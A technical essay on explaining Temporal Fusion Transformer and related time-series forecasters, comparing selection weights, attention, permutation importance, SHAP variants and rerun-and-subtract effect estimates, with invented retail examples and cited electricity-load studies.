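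Nicola and colleagues write that their article supports an earlier finding that built-in importance scores can conflict with permutation importance. They cite *Deep Learning for Time-Series Forecasting With Exogenous Variables in Energy Consumption* (Mohammadi, Napoles and Salgueiro, 2025), which compared several forecasters, including a TFT, on 1.6 million electricity records from London smart meters, combined with weather and socio-demographic data.

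Mohammadi and colleagues perturbed the features that different methods ranked highly and measured how much the forecasts worsened. Perturbing the top features by SHAP or permutation importance increased the error more than perturbing the top features by attention. Permutation importance correlated most strongly with the prediction errors.

This test shows what a trained model uses more directly than retraining does, because the model stays the same. But it favors permutation importance, which is itself the increase in error after a perturbation. The result for SHAP is less circular, though SHAP also works by replacing inputs. It is also unclear how far the finding applies to selection weights, because the study's abstract refers to "attention-based rankings", which could mean the TFT's selection weights, its attention weights over time steps, or both.

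The two studies therefore support each other less than the citation suggests. Mohammadi and colleagues found that attention was worse at identifying the inputs whose perturbation harms a forecast. Nicola and colleagues found in a retraining experiment that a new model did not need inputs that had some weight in the old one. Both results could hold even if a TFT's weights perfectly ranked how much it used each input.

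### The debate over attention weights

The doubts about selection weights resemble those in an older debate about attention weights. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace found that attention weights in neural networks that process text often correlated poorly with other measures of importance, such as gradients and the effect of leaving out a word. They also found that, in many individual cases, very different attention weights would have given almost the same prediction.

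The invented TFT for the stall illustrates the second finding. Its processed vectors for price, promotion and temperature are (2, −1), (0, 4) and (−1, 3). If the rest of the network just adds the two numbers in the selected vector, the three inputs contribute 1, 4 and 2 before weighting.

| Weights on price, promotion and temperature | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 0.665 × 1 + 0.245 × 4 + 0.090 × 2 | 1.825 |
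| 0.375, 0.100, 0.525 | 0.375 × 1 + 0.100 × 4 + 0.525 × 2 | 1.825 |

Price has the largest weight in the first row and temperature in the second, but both sets of weights lead to the same forecast. It is therefore hard to see why the first set should count as the explanation.

Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that Jain and Wallace had chosen the alternative weights separately for each case, while leaving the rest of the network unchanged. In the stall example, the second row matches the first on one day, but a real alternative would be a network that produces suitable weights on every other day too. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained whole networks to imitate the original predictions with different attention weights. Where they found such networks, the new weights were less useful than the original ones when transferred to a simpler model. They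 also recommended checking how much the weights vary between training runs and whether a model with equal weights predicts just as well. They concluded that the earlier results did not rule out attention as an explanation, and that whether it is one depends on what "explanation" means.

The evidence on the TFT is mixed by these standards. Lim and colleagues showed that its selection weights contribute to accuracy by testing the model with fixed coefficients in their place. But Hertel and colleagues' results show that the weights vary considerably between training runs. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection is a good reason not to dismiss weights merely because different weights could have produced the same forecast, but it does not establish that the largest weight belongs to the most important input.

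Comparisons in other fields also give mixed results. *Early Sepsis Detection Using Heterogeneous Structured ICU Data with Explainable Deep Learning* found that SHAP and attention both emphasised heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen saturation and lactate, but agreed less on glucose, white blood cell count, respiratory rate and temperature. Attention sometimes favoured vital signs that staff measure often, which the study attributes to the dense record these provide over time.

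The disagreement was greater in *Rigorous validation of graph-based network analysis reappraises biologically coherent ADHD-associated transcriptomic modules*, which used a network with attention to analyse gene activity in blood. The top 20 genes by attention included none of the top 20 by permutation importance or by SHAP. But the permutation and SHAP lists shared only two genes, so they are not a reliable standard for judging attention.

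### Masking the weights themselves

A recent test produced a more favourable result for attention. Joshi and Hauskrecht (2026), in *CVTA*, present a model that forecasts irregular measurements, such as those of patients in intensive care. To predict each variable, the model uses attention weights to combine the latest values and recent trends of all the variables. Joshi and Hauskrecht tested whether these weights are faithful. *A comprehensive analysis of perturbation methods in explainable AI feature attribution validation* defines faithfulness as the ability to identify the input features that were truly crucial for a model's prediction.

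Joshi and Hauskrecht set the three largest weights for each prediction to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1, and measured the change in squared error. They then did the same with the three smallest weights. The test used intensive-care data with 37 variables.

| Weights set to zero | Change in mean squared error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Three largest | +0.0417 | 0.0415 to 0.0420 |
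| Three smallest | −0.0000112 | −0.0000119 to −0.0000105 |

The model's usual error on these data was about 0.0023, so masking the three largest weights increased it almost twentyfold. The increase depended on what the model was predicting. For respiratory rate, the error rose from 0.0017 to 0.0603, while for troponin I, a marker of heart damage, it rose only from 0.0638 to 0.0759. Joshi and Hauskrecht conclude that the weights are faithful.

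The result shows that the model needs the variables with the largest weights more than those with the smallest. But the two interventions differ greatly in size. In one forecast of a patient's lactate level, the three largest weights added up to about 0.50, so removing them would double all the other weights. Setting three tiny weights to zero hardly changes the mixture, whatever the variables are. Masking three random variables, or several moderately weighted ones that also add up to 0.50, would be a fairer comparison. The test also does not check the order within the top three or among the 31 variables in the middle.

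CVTA's weights are also easier to interpret than a TFT's in one respect. They depend on which variables have been measured and how long ago, but not on the measured values. A higher lactate reading therefore cannot change the weight of another variable. In a TFT, each input's value can affect the weights of the whole group, so price could still influence the weights of promotion and temperature even if its own weight were set to zero.

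Even in CVTA, much of a prediction can bypass attention. The model starts with the latest value of the variable it is predicting and adds two corrections that use the weights. In the lactate example, the latest value was 16.96 and the corrections were +4.13 and +0.24, for a prediction of 21.33. The weights reflect only how the model combined information for the corrections.

### A direct test of the ranking

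A more direct test for the TFT would shuffle each input of a trained network, rank the inputs by how much accuracy is lost, and compare that ranking with the order of the weights. It would treat past and future inputs separately, shuffle closely correlated inputs together, and cover several datasets and training runs. High correlations between the two rankings would justify using the weights as a quick substitute for permutation importance, at least for similar models and data.

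Even if selection weights ranked the inputs exactly as shuffling does, the ranking would not show the direction of any effect. Shuffling an input reduces the accuracy of a TFT and its sign-reversed copy by the same amount, so the same ranking would be perfect for both networks.

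## Recovering effects from a trained Temporal Fusion Transformer

A TFT and its sign-reversed copy have the same selection weights but different forecasts, so an analyst who wants the direction of an effect has to look at the forecasts. The analyst runs the trained model twice, changes one input between the runs, and compares the forecasts. This requires no retraining and no access to the network's layers.

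### Rerun and subtract

The full procedure has six steps:

1. Choose a feature and two values to compare, such as no promotion and a promotion.
2. Choose the time steps at which to change it, such as next Friday.
3. Choose one output, such as the median forecast for that Friday.
4. For each case, run the model with the first value and again with the second. Leave every other input alone.
5. Subtract the first forecast from the second.
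6. Average the differences, but keep the individual ones.

For case $i$, a promotion on day $a$, forecast day $\tau$ and quantile $q$, the difference is

$$\Delta_i(q, a, \tau) = \hat y_i(q, \tau \mid x_a = \text{on}) - \hat y_i(q, \tau \mid x_a = \text{off})$$

Suppose a TFT forecasts Friday's sales at four invented stores.

| Store | Without promotion | With promotion | Difference | Change in percent |
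|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 52 | +12 | +30 |
| B | 55 | 66 | +11 | +20 |
| C | 60 | 75 | +15 | +25 |
| D | 45 | 43 | −2 | −4 |
| Mean | 50 | 59 | +9 | |

The mean effect is +9 sales, but the forecast for store D falls by 2. An analyst who kept only the mean would recommend the promotion for all four stores. The next step is to find out how D differs from the others, starting with how many promotions it had in the training data. If it had only two, the −2 may be due to chance in those two weeks, but if it had forty, the model may have picked up a real difference between the stores.

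These differences include everything the promotion does inside the network, including its influence on the weights of the other inputs.

Lim and colleagues' Retail model forecasts the logarithm of sales, so subtracting its outputs for store A would give 0.26, the logarithm of 52/40. To get a difference in sales, the analyst converts both forecasts back to sales before subtracting. This works for any quantile because the conversion does not change the order of the values.

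### Choosing the step, the horizon and the quantile

Changing one input on one day produces a whole grid of differences. For example, the beverage model in the PyTorch Forecasting tutorial predicts seven quantiles for each of six months, so each rerun returns 42 numbers per case. An invented grid for store A, with a promotion on Friday only, might look like this:

| Quantile | Thursday | Friday | Saturday | Sunday |
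|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | +3 | −4 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | +12 | −5 | −1 |
| 0.9 | 0 | +25 | −6 | −1 |

The median rises on Friday and falls on Saturday, as it would if customers stocked up. Averaging the median effects from Friday to Sunday gives +2, which hides this pattern. Friday's 0.9 quantile also rises much more than its 0.1 quantile, so the promotion makes sales less predictable as well as higher. The +25 is the difference between the 0.9 quantiles of two separate forecasts. It is not an upper limit on the promotion's effect, because the model does not predict how sales with and without the promotion would vary together.

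The zeros for Thursday follow from the TFT's design. Its second LSTM reads the future days in order, and its attention layer masks later days, so a change on Friday cannot alter the forecast for any earlier day. Real customers may well postpone their shopping if they know a promotion is coming, so the zeros are not evidence of how customers behave.

This restriction can make forecasts worse. Hertel and colleagues found that their TFT made large errors before Christmas because the holiday indicator for later days could not affect the forecasts for the first days of the horizon. In PyTorch Forecasting, the `causal_attention` setting controls the masking and is on by default, but a model trained with it off can use later days. Another solution is to add an input such as "days until the next holiday", which gives the model the information on the earlier day.

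The zeros are also useful for testing the analyst's code. If changing Friday's promotion in a masked TFT alters Thursday's forecast, the code has probably changed the wrong values.

### Future, past and static inputs

Known future inputs are the easiest to change, and they include the decisions a business can still make. The main difficulty is that some columns depend on one another. The beverage model receives the regular price and the percentage discount, so an analyst can change the discount alone. If the model also received the final price, that column would have to change too; otherwise the inputs would describe a product with a 20% discount and no reduction in price.

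To measure the effect of a past input, the analyst usually needs to change the whole series of values. Raising the temperature by 10 degrees at a single past hour creates an unrealistic spike, and the network's response to it is weak evidence of how warm weather affects the prediction. The analyst can instead raise all the hourly temperatures of the past week by 2 degrees, or replace them with those of another week from the same season.

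Past sales are harder to change because they often appear in several columns. The beverage data, for example, include sales volume, its logarithm, and average volumes by agency and by product. Changing only one of these columns would give the model contradictory records of the same month.

Changing a past promotion in the input can produce a forecast difference with a misleading sign. Suppose a store usually sells 45 drinks on a Friday but sold 60 last Friday during a promotion. If the analyst deletes the promotion from the record but leaves the 60, the model receives a history in which the store sold 60 drinks without a promotion. It may then forecast higher sales for next week. This difference correctly describes how the model uses the promotion record when past sales are fixed. To find what the model would have forecast without the promotion, the analyst must also lower last Friday's sales,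 which requires a separate estimate of how many sales the promotion added.

Static inputs are constant over the whole series, so an analyst must change them at every time step. The TFT in PyTorch Forecasting reads them at the first past step, so overwriting only the forecast period would leave its static inputs unchanged. The result also depends on the history that is kept. If an analyst changes a store's city but keeps its past sales, the difference in the forecast shows only what the city adds beyond those sales. Store numbers have no meaningful order, so their effect has no direction and can only be described as differences between pairs of stores.

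### What the forecasting libraries offer

PyTorch Forecasting's *BaseModel* documentation describes `predict_dependency`, a function that calculates partial dependence. The analyst supplies a variable and a list of values. For each value, the function overwrites the variable in the data and reruns the model. By default, it overwrites only the values in the forecast period.

The function has three kinds of output. "Series" gives one average prediction for each value. "Dataframe", the default, keeps the cases separate but averages each forecast over the horizon. It also reports a normalised prediction, which is the prediction divided by the one for the first value. "Raw" keeps every forecast step, so only this output could show a rise on Friday and a fall on Saturday.

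The beverage tutorial uses the default output to study 30 discounts from 0 to 30%. For a 15% discount, for example, the function sets the discount to 15% in all six forecast months and averages the model's predictions over those months. This suits a question about a permanent discount, but it does not show the effect of a discount in a single month.

The tutorial then plots the median of the normalised predictions, with a band from the 25th to the 75th percentile. For the four stores above, the normalised predictions would be 1.30, 1.20, 1.25 and 0.96. Their median is 1.23, and the band runs from 1.14 to 1.26 with linear interpolation. The whole band lies above 1, so the plot would hide the fall in store D's forecast, which a plot with one line per store would show.

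Normalising can also mix seasonal differences into the effect. In PyTorch Forecasting's *Source code for pytorch_forecasting.models.base_model*, from an older version, the function divides by the first prediction for each series. If the data contain forecasts for one store from both January and July, it divides all of them by the January forecast. The analyst can avoid this by calculating differences from the raw output.

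More specific changes require a lower-level function, `set_overwrite_values`. According to PyTorch Forecasting's *TimeSeriesDataSet*, this function can overwrite values in the past, the forecast period, both, or a chosen range of steps. It accepts a list of values as well as a single number, so an analyst can insert a whole temperature path. The analyst can then run the ordinary prediction function in quantile mode to get the effect on each quantile.

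The TFT explainer in Darts plots selection weights and attention, neither of which shows an effect, but users can find effects by rerunning the model themselves with changed inputs. For NeuralForecast, Nixtla documents an `explain` function with five methods, including integrated gradients (the default) and KernelSHAP. Users can choose which horizons, series and outputs to explain. Support for the TFT may depend on the installed version.

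### Accumulated local effects and gradients

Partial dependence sets the input to each value in turn for every case, which can give a January forecast July temperatures. Accumulated local effects avoid most of this by making small changes, but they are usually computed for a single number, and a forecasting input is a path of values. One solution is to sort the cases into intervals by the average temperature of the forecast week. For weeks that average between 10 and 15 degrees, the analyst shifts the whole temperature path until its average is 10, then until it is 15, and subtracts the first forecast from the second. The analyst then averages these differences within each interval and adds up the averages across intervals to get the curve. The shifts preserve the daily rise and fall in temperature and move no week by more than 5 degrees.

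With 1,000 forecasts, this takes 2,000 model calls, compared with 30,000 for a partial dependence curve with 30 points.

Gradients take even less computation, because one backward pass through the network gives the slope of one chosen output with respect to every numerical input at every time step. The libraries usually standardise numerical inputs, so the slope may need converting to the original units. If temperature has a standard deviation of 4 degrees, a slope of 6 sales per standard deviation is 1.5 sales per degree.

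A slope describes the effect of a very small change, so it is unreliable for inputs that jump between separate values. Suppose a promotion adds $12x^2$ to a model's sales prediction, where $x$ is 1 when the promotion is on and 0 when it is off. The slope at $x = 0$ is zero, but switching the promotion on adds 12 sales to the prediction. Running the model at both values of $x$, with the other inputs unchanged, and subtracting the predictions gives the correct effect.

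A prediction has no slope with respect to a categorical input. PyTorch Forecasting stores a weekday as an integer code and looks up the embedding for that code, so no valid input lies between codes 3 and 4. An analyst can calculate slopes with respect to the numbers in the embedding, but a small change in those numbers does not correspond to a change of weekday.

Integrated gradients have a similar difficulty. They can follow a straight line from Monday's embedding to Friday's, but the points in between represent no day of the week and did not occur in training. The total is still correct, because the contributions add up to the difference between the two forecasts. If only the weekday changes, however, rerunning the model with the new weekday and subtracting the forecasts gives the same answer with less calculation. Integrated gradients are more useful when many inputs change together, for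 example to divide the difference between this Friday's forecast and last Friday's among the inputs.

Benchmarks offer limited help in choosing between such methods. *WinTSR* (Islam and Fox, 2025) compared eleven explanation methods on five forecasters, none of them a TFT, using electricity and traffic data. One test masked the inputs with the highest scores, which should change the forecast a lot if the explanation method is good. Another masked all the other inputs, which should change the forecast very little. For one transformer on the electricity data, integrated gradients did best of the eleven methods on the first test and worst on the second.

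Their own method, WinTSR, had the best average rank on both datasets, but its scores don't show direction. It masks one input at one time step, takes the absolute change in the forecast, and multiplies this by a score for the importance of that time step. Without the absolute value, the change would be a signed difference like the one in the promotion example. The benchmark measures whether a method finds influential inputs, so a method can rank well without showing which way those inputs push the forecast.

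### SHAP for forecasters

Rerunning the model with one change to its inputs shows how that change affects the forecast. SHAP values instead divide the difference between a forecast and a baseline among all the inputs, which requires running the model with many different sets of inputs missing. A TFT needs every input to make a forecast, so the analyst has to fill in the missing values, and *On the Encoding of Calendar Features in Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) warns that filling them in with background data can create unrealistic combinations.

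Several methods adapt SHAP to time series, and they differ in what they treat as one input. Bento and colleagues introduced TimeSHAP in 2021 for recurrent classifiers. It can score features, time steps or single cells, where a cell is one feature at one step. It replaces missing values with a baseline such as the mean, and Zhao and colleagues note that it also shortens the sequence by pruning. WindowSHAP, from Nayebi and colleagues in 2023, treats neighbouring time steps as one window. TimeSHAP and WindowSHAP both produce signed contributions when they explain the forecast. Zhao and colleagues use their TempShap scores to explain the error instead, although they also tested a version based on the forecast.

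*TsSHAP* (2023) instead explains a simpler surrogate model that imitates the forecaster. It provides SHAP values, partial dependence plots and SHAP dependence plots, and can combine results over part of the horizon. Because these plots show the surrogate's responses, an analyst applying them to a TFT would first need to check that the surrogate reproduces the TFT's forecasts, and especially how they change when an input changes.

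The main obstacle to using SHAP directly is the amount of computation it needs. Hertel and colleagues worked this out for one forecast of hourly electricity load, using a week of history to predict the next week. The model receives 7 inputs for each of 168 past hours and 6 for each of 168 future hours, or 2,184 values in total. PermutationSHAP adds these values one at a time in random order, and each addition requires new forecasts.

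| | Each value separately | 13 groups |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs to add | 2,184 | 13 |
| Random orderings | 10 | 10 |
| Directions per ordering | 2 | 2 |
| Background samples for the missing inputs | 100 | 100 |
| Model calls (product of the above) | 4,368,000 | 26,000 |
| Measured time on a standard transformer | 484 seconds | 3.5 seconds |

The 13 groups are the seven past days of load and six other variables: hour, weekday, month, holidays, temperature and precipitation. Grouping cuts the number of calls by a factor of 168 and the running time by a factor of about 137.

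These times are for an ordinary transformer. On the same data, the TFT took 13.3 milliseconds per forecast, compared with 4.7 for the transformer. If that ratio also held for large batches, one explanation of a TFT would take about 23 minutes without groups and 10 seconds with them. A partial dependence curve with 30 points, averaged over 1,000 forecasts, needs 30,000 calls, slightly more than a grouped SHAP explanation of one forecast needs.

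Running each ordering in both directions doubles the sample and also puts each feature before and after every other feature equally often. In the model $10ab$, the feature that comes second gets all the credit, so averaging the two directions gives the exact SHAP values. Zhao and colleagues cite a proof that one ordering and its reverse always give exact values if inputs interact only in pairs. A TFT can contain more complicated interactions, so it needs more orderings.

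Replacing missing inputs with one fixed baseline would cut the number of calls for the ungrouped version by a factor of 100, to 43,680. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, using the training mean as the baseline gave results that agreed with averaging over sampled values. Their datasets contain weather, electrical-equipment and exchange-rate measurements, for which a mean is at least a possible value, so the result may not extend to weekdays and holidays.

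Grouping saves time but loses detail. In the 13-group version, all the holiday values for both weeks form one group. That group's SHAP value can show that the holiday calendar lowers Wednesday's forecast, but not whether the effect comes from Wednesday's own holiday or Tuesday's. An analyst could split the group by day, which would take more model calls, or remove one holiday and rerun the model.

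SHAP dependence plots also require a choice of lag and horizon. Each explanation by Hertel and colleagues contains 168 values per group, one for each predicted hour, but they plotted only the values for the 24th hour. The horizontal axis can show only one of the 336 input temperatures, and they chose the one at the predicted hour. The plot could look quite different for the 150th hour, or with the previous day's temperature on the axis.

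### Impossible inputs and awkward baselines

Sampling each value separately can produce unrealistic sequences of times, such as midnight on Monday followed by noon on Friday, an example from Hertel and colleagues. It can also produce 30 °C in winter or sudden jumps in electricity load. The model's training did not determine what it should forecast for such inputs, but it still returns a forecast, and SHAP includes that forecast in the average.

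Their version of WindowSHAP avoids the worst cases by replacing whole groups. It draws 24 consecutive hours of load or 336 consecutive hours of temperature from the training data, and it shifts the calendar variables by a random amount instead of shuffling them. The substituted temperatures are realistic in themselves, but they may come from July when the month is January. Shifting the hour by five without shifting the weekday also makes Monday turn into Tuesday at five in the morning.

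When rerunning the model with one change, the analyst can prevent these problems by limiting that change. Replacement temperatures can come from the same month in other years. A new start date should change the hour, weekday, month and holidays together. Counting the training cases that resemble the changed input also helps. If no store in the data offered more than a 20% discount, the curve between 20 and 30% is extrapolation.

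A fixed baseline creates its own problems for calendar inputs. If the baseline is an ordinary working day, the holiday variable contributes zero on every ordinary day because its value matches the baseline. If the baseline were a holiday, the variable would make a non-zero contribution on those same days. Hertel and colleagues point out that the weekday variable has no natural baseline sequence. Every real sequence starts on a particular day, and seven Mondays in a row never happen. Comparing two alternatives, such as "this Wednesday as a holiday" and "this Wednesday as a working day", avoids the need for a neutral baseline.

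### Checking a recovered effect

The simplest test is to rerun the model without changing anything. The predictions should be identical. If they are not, the analyst may have left on dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of the network.

Repeating the SHAP calculation with new random orderings shows how much each estimated contribution changes. This is a better test of accuracy than checking that the contributions add up to the forecast minus the baseline. The sum check can catch programming errors, but Zhao and colleagues prove that, with a fixed baseline, the total is correct after any number of orderings, even one. The errors in the individual contributions cancel in the sum.

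Variation between training runs needs a separate test, because an effect calculated correctly for one network may not appear in others that forecast equally well. In the experiments by Hertel and colleagues, the selection weights varied by more than five percentage points between runs, but this does not show whether the effects varied too. The analyst can train five TFTs from different starting values and repeat the promotion comparison with each. Mean effects of +9, +7, +10, +8 and +9 would be reassuring. Effects of +9, +2, −4, +12 and +6 would mean that the data and training procedure do not determine the promotion's effect, even if each network forecasts well. If a business averages the five networks' forecasts, the effect in the combined forecast is exactly the average of their effects.

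The analyst should also check whether the model was trained to favour a particular direction. PyTorch Forecasting lets users add monotone constraints, which penalise the network during training if its forecast moves the wrong way when a chosen future input rises. If discounts had such a constraint, a rising discount curve mostly confirms that the constraint worked and is not independent evidence that customers respond to discounts.

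None of these checks can establish that an effect on the forecast is also an effect on sales. If the retailer ran its promotions mainly in busy weeks that the inputs do not identify, all five networks may give an effect of +9 and still be wrong about sales, like the seaside stall's price forecaster. Randomly assigning promotions to stores would test the effect on sales directly.

### What effects add to the weights in practice

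The beverage tutorial applies both approaches to the same TFT. The selection weights place price-related variables among the top inputs for the forecast period. The dependence plot shows how the forecast changes as the discount goes from 0 to 30%. Unlike the weights, it shows the direction and size of the change, and whether a second 10% discount does as much as the first. The tutorial does not discuss the shape of the curve. The curve would be weak evidence about beverage customers anyway, because this TFT had a larger error than repeating the last observed volume.

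The electricity study by Hertel and colleagues illustrates the same gap with more reliable forecasts. On German load data, the TFT gave its largest weights among future inputs to the hour, temperature and weekday. These weights do not show whether the model predicts more demand in cold weather, in hot weather or in both. The study does not recover effects from the TFT itself, but the SHAP dependence plot for their own model, SHAPformer, shows that low temperatures raise its forecast, particularly below 15 °C during the day and below 0 °C at night.

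The TFT may not respond to temperature in the same way. Its forecast error on these data was 391 megawatts, compared with 266 for SHAPformer, so the two models learned different things. Shifting the temperature path in the trained TFT by a few degrees, separately for winter and summer weeks, would show how its forecasts respond. This would require two model calls per forecast.

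## Forecasting models that report effects themselves

An analyst has to rerun a trained TFT to find out whether an input raises or lowers the forecast. Some other forecasting models provide signed contributions or effect curves more directly, because they are designed to work with missing inputs or to add up separate terms. An analyst can also train a TFT so that an input moves the forecast in a direction chosen in advance.

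### SHAPformer forecasts from any subset of its inputs

SHAPformer, the transformer that Hertel and colleagues designed, can forecast without some of its inputs, so its SHAP values require no substitute data. The method has four steps:

1. Divide the inputs into groups, such as the seven past days of load and six other variables in the German load data.
2. During training, hide each group with a probability of 50%, making a new random selection for every example. The network learns to forecast from whatever is left.
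3. To explain a forecast, run the trained network on every subset of the groups. Thirteen groups have 2¹³ = 8,192 subsets.
4. Use these forecasts to calculate each group's average effect on the prediction as the groups join in different orders. This gives every group a signed contribution to each of the 168 forecast hours.

The network hides a group through its attention layers, which mix vectors using softmax weights. It sets the attention score $a_i$ of a hidden vector to minus infinity, so that

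$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{a_i}}{\sum_j e^{a_j}} = 0$$

For example, scores of 1, 0 and −1 give weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Hiding the first vector changes the weights to 0, 0.731 and 0.269, so nothing from that vector reaches the next layer. SHAPformer hides variables in the layer that combines the inputs at each time step, and past days in the layers that combine time steps.

The calculation in step 4 uses Owen values, a variant of Shapley values for grouped inputs, so that past load gets no extra credit for being split into seven daily inputs. Suppose that any one of the seven past days, or the hour of the day, is enough to reveal a pattern that raises the forecast by 12. Ordinary Shapley values would give each of these eight inputs 1.5, so past load would get 10.5 in total and the hour only 1.5. Owen values first give past load and the hour 6 each, then divide the 6 for past load among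 the seven days.

The contributions are exact for this network because the calculation includes every subset. They can still be wrong about the data if the network forecasts badly from some subsets. On the artificial electricity series, where the true contributions are known, SHAPformer's contributions to individual forecasts were off by 0.016 on average. Three sampling methods applied to an ordinary transformer had errors of 0.049 to 0.063. The random noise in that series has a standard deviation of 0.05.

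### What SHAPformer's curves show on real data

Hertel and colleagues plotted the contributions against the input values for electricity load in south-west Germany and for electricity prices in Germany and Luxembourg. Holidays lowered the load forecast, though less at night, and cold weather raised it. Load forecasts were higher in winter except in December, probably because industry slows around Christmas. Stronger wind lowered the price forecast roughly linearly. This fits what the researchers know about the market, where more wind power leaves less demand for other plants to meet.

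In one forecast from late December 2019, the holiday variable contributed positively on weekdays. Hertel and colleagues think low demand was the model's baseline for December, so marking a day as a non-holiday raised the forecast. On this reading, the positive contribution does not mean that holidays raise demand.

Correlated inputs can cause a more serious misreading. If training minimises squared error, the best forecast from a subset of inputs is the average outcome among cases that match them. A perfectly trained SHAPformer would therefore give the same contributions as conditional sampling. At the seaside stall, where the owner usually charges more in high season, these are:

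| Season | Contribution of a low price | Contribution of a high price | Effect of the price rise on the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | −6 | −2 | −20 |
| High | +2 | +6 | −20 |

In both seasons, a dependence plot would rise by 4 as the price goes up, although the full model lowers its forecast by 20. Hertel and colleagues argue that SHAPformer's explanations are true to both the model and the data, but this example suggests that these two aims can conflict when inputs are correlated. To predict the result of a price change, the analyst should still rerun the model with the new price, which is as easy with SHAPformer as with a TFT.

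### The cost of trying every subset

| | Load data | Price data | Artificial data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 13 | 13 | 14 |
| Time per explanation, SHAPformer | 0.60 s | 0.73 s | 21.90 s |
| Time per explanation, WindowSHAP | 3.54 s | 5.89 s | 7.84 s |
| Training time, SHAPformer | 3.46 h | 0.38 h | 10.55 h |
| Training time, ordinary transformer | 0.26 h | 0.18 h | 0.90 h |
| Forecast error, SHAPformer | 265.9 MW | €33.00/MWh | 0.060 |
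| Forecast error, ordinary transformer | 263.1 MW | €35.79/MWh | 0.059 |

SHAPformer's accuracy was close to the ordinary transformer's on two datasets and better on the third. It took two to twelve times as long to train on the price and artificial data, and thirteen times as long on the load data. On the load data, it produced each explanation about three seconds faster than WindowSHAP, so it would take roughly 3,900 explanations to make up for the extra 3.2 hours of training.

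Explanations took 36 times as long on the artificial data. Hertel and colleagues attribute this to the exponential growth in the number of subsets, but one more group only doubles that number. The larger network they used for these data probably explains much of the remaining increase.

The exponential growth limits how detailed the explanations can be. To separate the effects of Tuesday's and Wednesday's holidays, for example, an analyst could give each of the 14 days its own holiday group, but this would increase the number of groups from 13 to 26. At the same speed per subset, explaining one load forecast would take about 82 minutes instead of 0.6 seconds. Approximating the SHAP values from only some of the subsets would reduce this time, but Hertel and colleagues leave that approximation to future work.

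### Withholding inputs from pretrained forecasters

Some newer forecasters can already work with missing inputs, so they do not need SHAPformer's special training. After training on large collections of time series, they can forecast a new series without further training. In *Explainable Load Forecasting with Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models*, Hertel, Nikoltchovska and colleagues (2026) calculated SHAP values for two such models, Chronos-2 and TabPFN-TS, by leaving out some of their inputs.

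They divided past load into four periods: the last day, the rest of the last week, the three weeks before that, and everything earlier. Holidays, temperature and solar irradiance made up three more groups, so each explanation required 2⁷ = 128 runs. To withhold the earliest load values, they shortened the history. For gaps in the middle or at the end, they marked the values as missing in Chronos-2 and deleted the corresponding rows in TabPFN-TS. To withhold holidays, temperature or solar irradiance, they removed the whole variable.

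The table shows results for 24-hour forecasts of load in the same German region, over a test year ending in September 2025.

| Model | Mean absolute error | Time per explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer trained on 8.75 years of local data | 150.2 MW | – |
| Chronos-2 | 156.2 MW | 5.12 s |
| TabPFN-TS | 163.2 MW | 366.84 s |
| Transformer trained on one year of local data | 213.4 MW | – |
| Chronos-2, past load only | 214.0 MW | – |
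| TabPFN-TS, past load only | 238.1 MW | – |

Both pretrained models were nearly as accurate as a transformer trained on almost nine years of local data. All the models that used weather received the actual weather instead of a forecast, so their errors would be larger in practice.

The contributions have plausible directions. Holidays lowered the forecast, and the holiday variable raised it on the first working day afterwards. Below 15 °C, the forecast was lower if the day was warmer than the previous one and higher if it was colder, so the same temperature could raise or lower the forecast depending on the day before. More sunlight lowered the forecast, probably because rooftop solar panels reduce demand on the grid.

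Sundays counted as holidays in the data, and TabPFN-TS used this information to lower its Sunday forecasts. Chronos-2 hardly used it on Sundays, apparently because it inferred the weekly pattern from past load.

In Chronos-2, holidays and weather accounted for about 11% of importance by absolute SHAP value, but including them reduced the forecast error by 27%. Past load has most of the importance because it supplies the general level and daily pattern of demand. An input that makes small corrections on a few difficult days can improve accuracy considerably.

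The method is weak when it withholds all past load, because a pretrained model that receives only temperatures has no information about whether demand is 100 or 10,000 megawatts. Comparisons without any past load make up a fifth of the weight in temperature's SHAP value, for example, because temperature comes before all four periods of past load in one fifth of the orderings. When every input was missing, Hertel and colleagues used average past load as the forecast, which is a sensible starting point but not a model prediction. They did not know the true contributions for these data and judged the results against domain knowledge.

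*On the Encoding of Calendar Features in Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models* later applied the approach to two other pretrained models, TiRex-2 and TimesFM-3.

### Additive models draw one curve per input

An additive model learns a separate curve $f_j$ for each input and adds their values to a constant $c$:

$$f(x) = c + \sum_j f_j(x_j)$$

*Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (2025) calls these curves shape functions and notes that they can be splines, polynomials or neural networks. If $f_1$ is the temperature curve, warming from 8 to 18 degrees changes the prediction by $f_1(18) - f_1(8)$, whatever the other inputs are. The curve is therefore the effect, as *Forecasting time series with constraints* (2025) also points out, so the analyst can plot it without sampling or averaging.

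Some forecasting models use ideas from additive models without keeping this property. Jiang, Li and Chen (2024), in *Interpretable Short-Term Load Forecasting via Multi-Scale Temporal Decomposition*, separate past load into trends and remainders at five time scales. Their model passes each weather and calendar input through its own small LSTM, multiplies each output by a learned "significance" score, and adds the results into a single series. Transformers and other networks then combine that series with the components of past load.

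The signs of the significance scores do not show the direction of an effect. For example, humidity's score for Belgian load was −0.3431, but reversing the signs of both this score and the humidity LSTM's output would leave every forecast the same. The networks that follow can also change the direction. These extra layers brought little improvement in a test on unscaled data, where the model's mean squared error was 1.81 × 10⁸, compared with 1.83 × 10⁸ for a neural additive model, which uses one neural network per input.

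Brusaferri, Ramin and Ballarino (2025), in *From Distributional to Quantile Neural Basis Models*, keep one curve per input in a model of electricity prices. It predicts 99 quantiles for each of the next 24 hours:

$$\hat y(q, h) = \beta_{q,h} + \sum_i V_{q,h,i}\, f_i(x_i)$$

Each input has a single shape $f_i$, which the coefficient $V$ scales or turns upside down for each quantile $q$ and hour $h$. An input can therefore raise the 0.9 quantile and lower the 0.1 quantile, or raise one hour's forecast and lower the next. A TFT selection weight does not show which of these effects an input has.

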